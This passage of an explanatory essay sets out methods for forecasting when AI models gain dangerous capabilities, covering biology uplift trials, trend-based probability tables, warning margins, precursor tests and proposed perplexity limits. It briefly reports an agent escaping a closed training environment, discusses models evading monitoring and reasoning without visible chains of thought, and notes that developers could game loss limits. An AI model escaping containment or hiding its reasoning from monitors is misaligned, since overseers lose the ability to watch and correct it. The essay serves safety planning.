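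Novices gain much more from models when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent across a range of biology tests, although they gained nothing on one long-answer virology test. A September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), also concludes that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The pattern seems similar for professional researchers. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that scientists use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

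An actual attack would require much more than the trial did. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. The virus they made is also generally considered easier to produce than influenza. The forecasters' estimates reflect this difference. They put the risk of an outbreak at 0.3 percent if 5 percent of the novices with models succeeded in a future trial, and at 1.3 percent if 50 percent did. A tenfold increase in laboratory success raised their estimate only about fourfold.

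For novices, then, a model can pass the threshold on the test long before it passes the other two. The gap could be much smaller for a trained virologist who has the laboratory skills and lacks only specialised advice. The trial provides no evidence about such people, and METR warns that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run.

### Newer models and later evidence

The models in the trial are now old. Participants started with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They got GPT-5 two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150, 24 points below the record in November 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that the most capable models could do.

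*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyzes the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and suggests that newer models would help more. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials for the DNA task, but only 29 used a workable plan in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41 percent) succeeded. Many of the others failed at least partly because of decisions they could have made correctly at a computer, and the models often gave wrong advice about those decisions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

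If all 60 had used a workable plan and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have assembled the DNA, or 32 percent of the group instead of 16. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose a good plan may also have been better at the practical work. Even so, producing the virus would have become the bottleneck. Only 18 percent did it, so no more than 18 percent could have completed all three tasks. A newer model might improve that task too, but the reanalysis of the DNA task doesn't measure by how much.

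AISI, the British institute behind the hacking tests, is more worried. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with access to models were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. It also quotes the institute's finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with access to a model. The second finding conflicts with the trial less than it seems to, because 55 percent of the trial's participants who had only the internet also managed to grow the cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult for beginners.

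Repeating the trial with current models would be the best way to settle this. METR recommends running such trials about every six months, but the first cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of work, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. The forecasters expected 7 percent of novices with models to succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. They made these cautious forecasts just after learning that their previous one was too high. In the first survey, however, a slow forecast for 2030 turned out to be badly wrong.

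### Human judgement and aggregate curves

All of these forecasts were human judgements, and neither survey compared them with a fitted curve, so the error on the virology test isn't evidence against forecasting from aggregates. If anything, it is a reason to try it, because the test score is a benchmark total, and the general-score methods in the earlier backtests missed benchmark dates by about a year at most. We don't know whether a curve would have done as well here, especially since nobody had yet measured the virologists' score.

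The trial does count against using aggregate curves to predict when novices will be able to do the laboratory work, on the assumption that they can do it once models score highly on biology tests. Participants with access to a model that had already matched the top team on the virology test completed the core tasks no more often than people without models. Even a forecaster who had predicted the test score perfectly would have needed to know how test scores translate into laboratory success, and there was no earlier trial of this size from which to estimate that.

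The two errors also can't be corrected in the same way. Bringing every date forward would have made the forecasts for the trial even worse, though it would have been a natural response to the first survey, after which AI seemed to be moving faster than experts thought.

The trial also does not show that laboratory success is unrelated to general ability. It provides one measurement with one generation of models, and showing a trend takes several. If 25 percent of novices with models succeeded in a repeat of the same size, the change would be unmistakable, but a gradual rise would be much harder to see. The forecasts for 2026 and 2030 were success rates of 7 and 11 percent. Reliably distinguishing the two would take about 800 people with models in each trial, ten times as many as Active Site had.

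## Writing the forecast with probabilities, release dates and warning margins

The forecaster should give the probability that the capability will arrive by each of several dates, rather than a single date such as "September 2027". A company deciding when to pay for safeguards needs to know how likely the capability is to arrive earlier. She starts from the trend-based estimate, widens its range to allow for models that are unusually good in one field, and adds a separate chance that a new training method breaks the trend.

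### Probabilities for each date

In the earlier example, the best model had an ECI of 174, the target's threshold was 185 ± 8, and the best score was rising by 14 points a year. Suppose the domain residuals of past models in hacking have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(8² + 5²) ≈ 9.4 points. On a bell curve, that leaves a 12 percent chance that the best model can already do the task. If testers try it and it fails, the forecaster can drop that case and scale up the others. The chance of an onset by a given date is then:

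(Φ((g − 11)/9.4) − Φ(−11/9.4)) / (1 − Φ(−11/9.4))

Here g is the number of points the best score gains by that date, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations.

The gain depends on whether the trend holds, and recent trends have broken. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI published. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted measuring the losses on a small amount of text.

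A single model can also jump ahead of the trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months, and asks whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line through the company's earlier models, or about five months ahead. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above the same line. This gives forecasters reason to treat a jump as a separate scenario instead of making the whole trend steeper.

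She might give a 70 percent chance to the current trend and 20 percent to a new method that adds 8 points to models' hacking within three months. Eight points is about seven months of growth, which is how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the hacking trend. The last 10 percent goes to a slowdown to 6 points a year, the rate for models that don't reason. The chances of an onset are then:

| Months from now | Trend continues | Jump | Slowdown | Combined |
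|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 45% | 4% | 17% |
| 6 | 24% | 62% | 9% | 30% |
| 12 | 57% | 86% | 20% | 59% |
| 18 | 84% | 97% | 34% | 81% |
| 24 | 96% | over 99% | 48% | 92% |

The jump scenario has a weight of one fifth but contributes more than half of the combined chance at three months. By 24 months it has little effect on the combined chance, and the slowdown scenario accounts for most of the remaining doubt. The weights are judgements, so the forecaster should check how much they affect the result. Doubling the jump scenario's weight, with the extra taken from the current-trend scenario, raises the three-month chance from 17 to 24 percent but the twelve-month chance only from 59 to 65 percent.

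### Releases and internal checkpoints

The probabilities in the table rise smoothly, but the best public model changes only when a developer releases a better one. If the forecaster expects new record models in 3, 6 and 12 months, she should put the probability of onset at 17 percent for the first release, 13 percent for the second and 29 percent for the third. Between releases, the onset can come only from better elicitation of existing models. The trend line crosses the threshold of 185 in month 10, between the second and third releases, so the onset would come with the release in month 12, or in month 6 if that model is at least 4 points above the trend.

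Release dates also depend on factors other than capability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. A dangerous capability can itself delay a release, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. The capability may then appear publicly long after the company has it.

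Companies can go months without releasing their strongest models. A report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes three unreleased models on a chart that Anthropic published in December. They date from August, September and November 2026, and the last is well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. For misuse by ordinary customers, the forecaster should predict the release date. For theft of the model, or harm the model does by itself inside the company, the forecaster should predict the date of the first internal checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) that has the capability. Barnett and Thiergart warn that training a powerful misaligned model and using it internally could already lead to a loss of control (*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, 2024).

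### When to start preparing

Suppose safeguards take 6 months to prepare and a model can arrive 7 months ahead of the trend. Preparation must then begin 13 months before the trend date, which is December 2026 for a trend date of January 2028. A company that waits until July 2027, six months before the trend date, starts a month after the early model has arrived and finishes in January 2028, after seven months without protection.

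The 7-month figure comes from one model, and its 90 percent interval runs from 3 to 13 months. At the upper end, preparation has to start 19 months before the trend date. Forecasters can also choose the margin from the backtests, where the typical error in onset dates was nine months. If the errors follow a bell curve, a model has about a 22 percent chance of arriving more than 7 months early. With a 15-month margin, the chance of a model arriving earlier than the margin allows falls to 5 percent, and preparation has to start 21 months before the trend date.

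The acceptable risk of having safeguards too late depends on the costs of being early and being late. If each month early costs $1 million and each month late costs $19 million, the average cost is lowest when the chance of being late is 1/(1 + 19), or 5 percent. A company that updates its forecast only every three months should widen its warning margin by up to three months, because it may take that long to notice that the trend date has moved closer.

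Long margins can make almost every safeguard look overdue. Companies can reduce this problem by splitting the work into stages. A bank might list its old systems 21 months before the trend date, which costs little, and start replacing them 13 months before it. But companies can't apply a margin when there is no trend date to subtract it from, as with AISI's network Zero Energy.

### Tests for precursor skills

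A precursor test looks for an easier skill that should appear before the dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers work out ways a future model could cause harm, choose skills it would acquire on the way, and design tasks to measure them. If a model passes, the developer stops until sufficient precautions are in place.

The precursor has to be necessary for the dangerous capability. If a model can reach the same result by another route, it may become dangerous without ever passing the test. Barnett and Thiergart, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that some precursors are fairly safe to assume necessary. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they argue that nobody can rigorously justify such claims at present, especially about AI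 systems acting on their own, which may use methods that no human attacker would.

The precursor also has to appear before the dangerous capability. A necessary skill can't come later than the dangerous one, but both can appear in the same model if a common cause, such as a better training method, improves them together. Better elicitation can also make both appear at once. In an example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a set of memory flaws in a standard test. With a new set of tools, the same model exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. A test with the old tools would have missed both the precursor skill and the dangerous one.

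Even if the precursor appears before the target capability, the gap between them must be long enough for someone to notice and respond. With a test every 3 months and 6 months of preparation, the gap must be at least 9 months, or 10.5 ECI points at the current rate. If an 8-point jump can occur during that time, the gap must be nearly 19 points. For the target at 185, the precursor's threshold would have to be about 166. The best model passed that level some time ago, so a sufficiently early warning would already have gone off.

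Testing on a fixed schedule is risky when progress is uneven. A developer can instead test after every fixed gain in ability, whether the gain comes from more compute or better algorithms. Outsiders who track only compute could miss much of this progress. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train.

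Barnett and Thiergart's objections are strong against anyone who takes a failed precursor test as proof of safety, but a forecaster only needs the test to improve her estimate. Suppose that before the test she gives a 30 percent chance of an onset within six months. She also thinks that a precursor would already be visible in 70 percent of cases where the onset is that close, and in 30 percent of cases where it isn't. If the model passes, Bayes' rule raises her estimate to 50 percent. If the model fails, her estimate falls to about 16 percent, which is still well above zero.

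Precursor tasks have had a mixed record since 2024. Wang's reanalysis of simple language tasks found no clear sign that models learn a combined task in step with its supposed prerequisites. AISI's first simulated company network provided a better precursor, because completing all 32 steps of the attack requires completing half of them. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, and Mythos Preview completed the whole attack two months after Opus 4.6 was released. The Opus 4.6 result was a correct warning, but two months was far too short for preparations that take six.

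For Zero Energy, OpenAI's tests of an unreleased model gave almost four months' warning. The tests used an earlier copy of the dangerous model itself, so they required access to the model before release but didn't depend on finding the right precursor. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the law to require embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with access much like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. If these evaluators can test checkpoints during training, they could test much more often than models are released.

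### A limit based on text prediction

Regulators or companies could also limit an aggregate score without forecasting individual skills. OpenAI made such a proposal in November 2026, when Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and that each developer not pass a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a limit on perplexity is also a limit on loss. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

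Altman and Brockman want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but passing each one would require proof that safeguards are sufficient. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They argue that companies must share the rules, because otherwise careful ones fall behind. According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

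There is a good case for basing a limit on loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, so a limit could apply early. A limit on loss would also account for more efficient training, which a limit on compute would miss. Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, calls perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits on.

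Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's losses and offered to work on shared measures. He too wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, but he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports them, with his figures, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

Kaplan's most important objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. On Anthropic's internal capability score, GPT-4o has 127 points and o1 has 142.5, although their losses are almost equal. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, compared with o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica notes that o3's loss is roughly the same as GPT-4o's. If these points are comparable to ECI points, the 22-point gap between o3 and GPT-4o equals about 19 months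 of growth at the current rate.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss gets worse but the model doesn't get weaker. And if only pretraining has a limit, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and he says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

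The first objection applies to a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal includes other measurements. Kaplan would also track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, so the two companies are closer than the exchange suggests. The second objection is harder to answer, because developers already measure loss on different text and split it into tokens differently. OpenAI, for example, used a sample of its own code. Until outsiders can run the same measurement on every model, a company's loss is comparable mainly with its own earlier results.

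A limit on loss could delay a dangerous skill. Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models suggests that their ECI would still rise about 52 percent as fast if loss stayed fixed. In the example, growth would fall from 14 to 7.3 points a year, and the 11-point gap would take 18 months to close instead of 9, with a 95 percent interval of 13 to 27 months. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the best closed models. The delay could also be shorter for hacking than for general ability, because companies would probably put more reinforcement learning into programming.

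The loss at which models learn a skill can change with the training data, so we can't tell whether a model has the skill from which side of a limit it falls on. Setting a limit to prevent a particular kind of attack would require knowing that loss in advance.

Solving problems without writing down the reasoning is one safety-relevant skill that does seem to follow loss closely. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence showing that models with lower perplexity consistently do more of this. Such models are harder to monitor, so perplexity is a fairly sensible basis for OpenAI's first limit. But a new architecture can increase the skill further, so even this limit would also need a direct test.

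### Recording and scoring

The forecaster should publish her probabilities with everything someone else would need to check them: the exact question, the test results behind the threshold, the version of the index, the weight given to each scenario and the date of the most recent data. She should also name the event that will count as the onset and who will decide whether it has happened. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require a similar list from developers who use evaluations to argue that a model is safe, and to have outside experts review each assumption.

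She can then score each probability with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the onset came by that date and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the onset in the example comes in month 10, the combined forecast averages 0.066 over its five dates, and the forecast that assumes the current trend averages 0.056. If the onset comes in month 2, they average 0.278 and 0.320. Allowing for a jump makes the forecast slightly worse when progress follows the trend and better when a model arrives early.

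The exact onset date is often unknown. If a model fails in month 5 and the next one tested succeeds in month 8, nobody knows whether the capability existed in month 6. The forecaster should leave month 6 out of the score or report the score for both possibilities. Otherwise, infrequent testing will make late forecasts look better than they were.

A single onset also provides little evidence about how well a forecasting method works. Barnett and Thiergart note that forecasters lack a track record, and that there may be too few generations of models to build one before the danger arrives. Forecasting many harmless tasks with the same method would partly address this. If a forecaster gives each of 20 tasks a 30 percent chance of being solved by a given date, about six should be solved by then, and anything from two to ten would be unsurprising if the tasks were independent. They aren't fully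 independent, because one new training method can bring many onsets forward at once, so 20 tasks from the same few months provide less evidence than 20 spread over several years.

A warning can also change the outcome. If a developer reads the forecast and delays a release, the capability appears publicly later than predicted and the forecast looks alarmist. To score the forecast fairly, the forecaster can ask the developer to record privately when its internal models first pass the test, and to disclose that date once the safeguards are in place.
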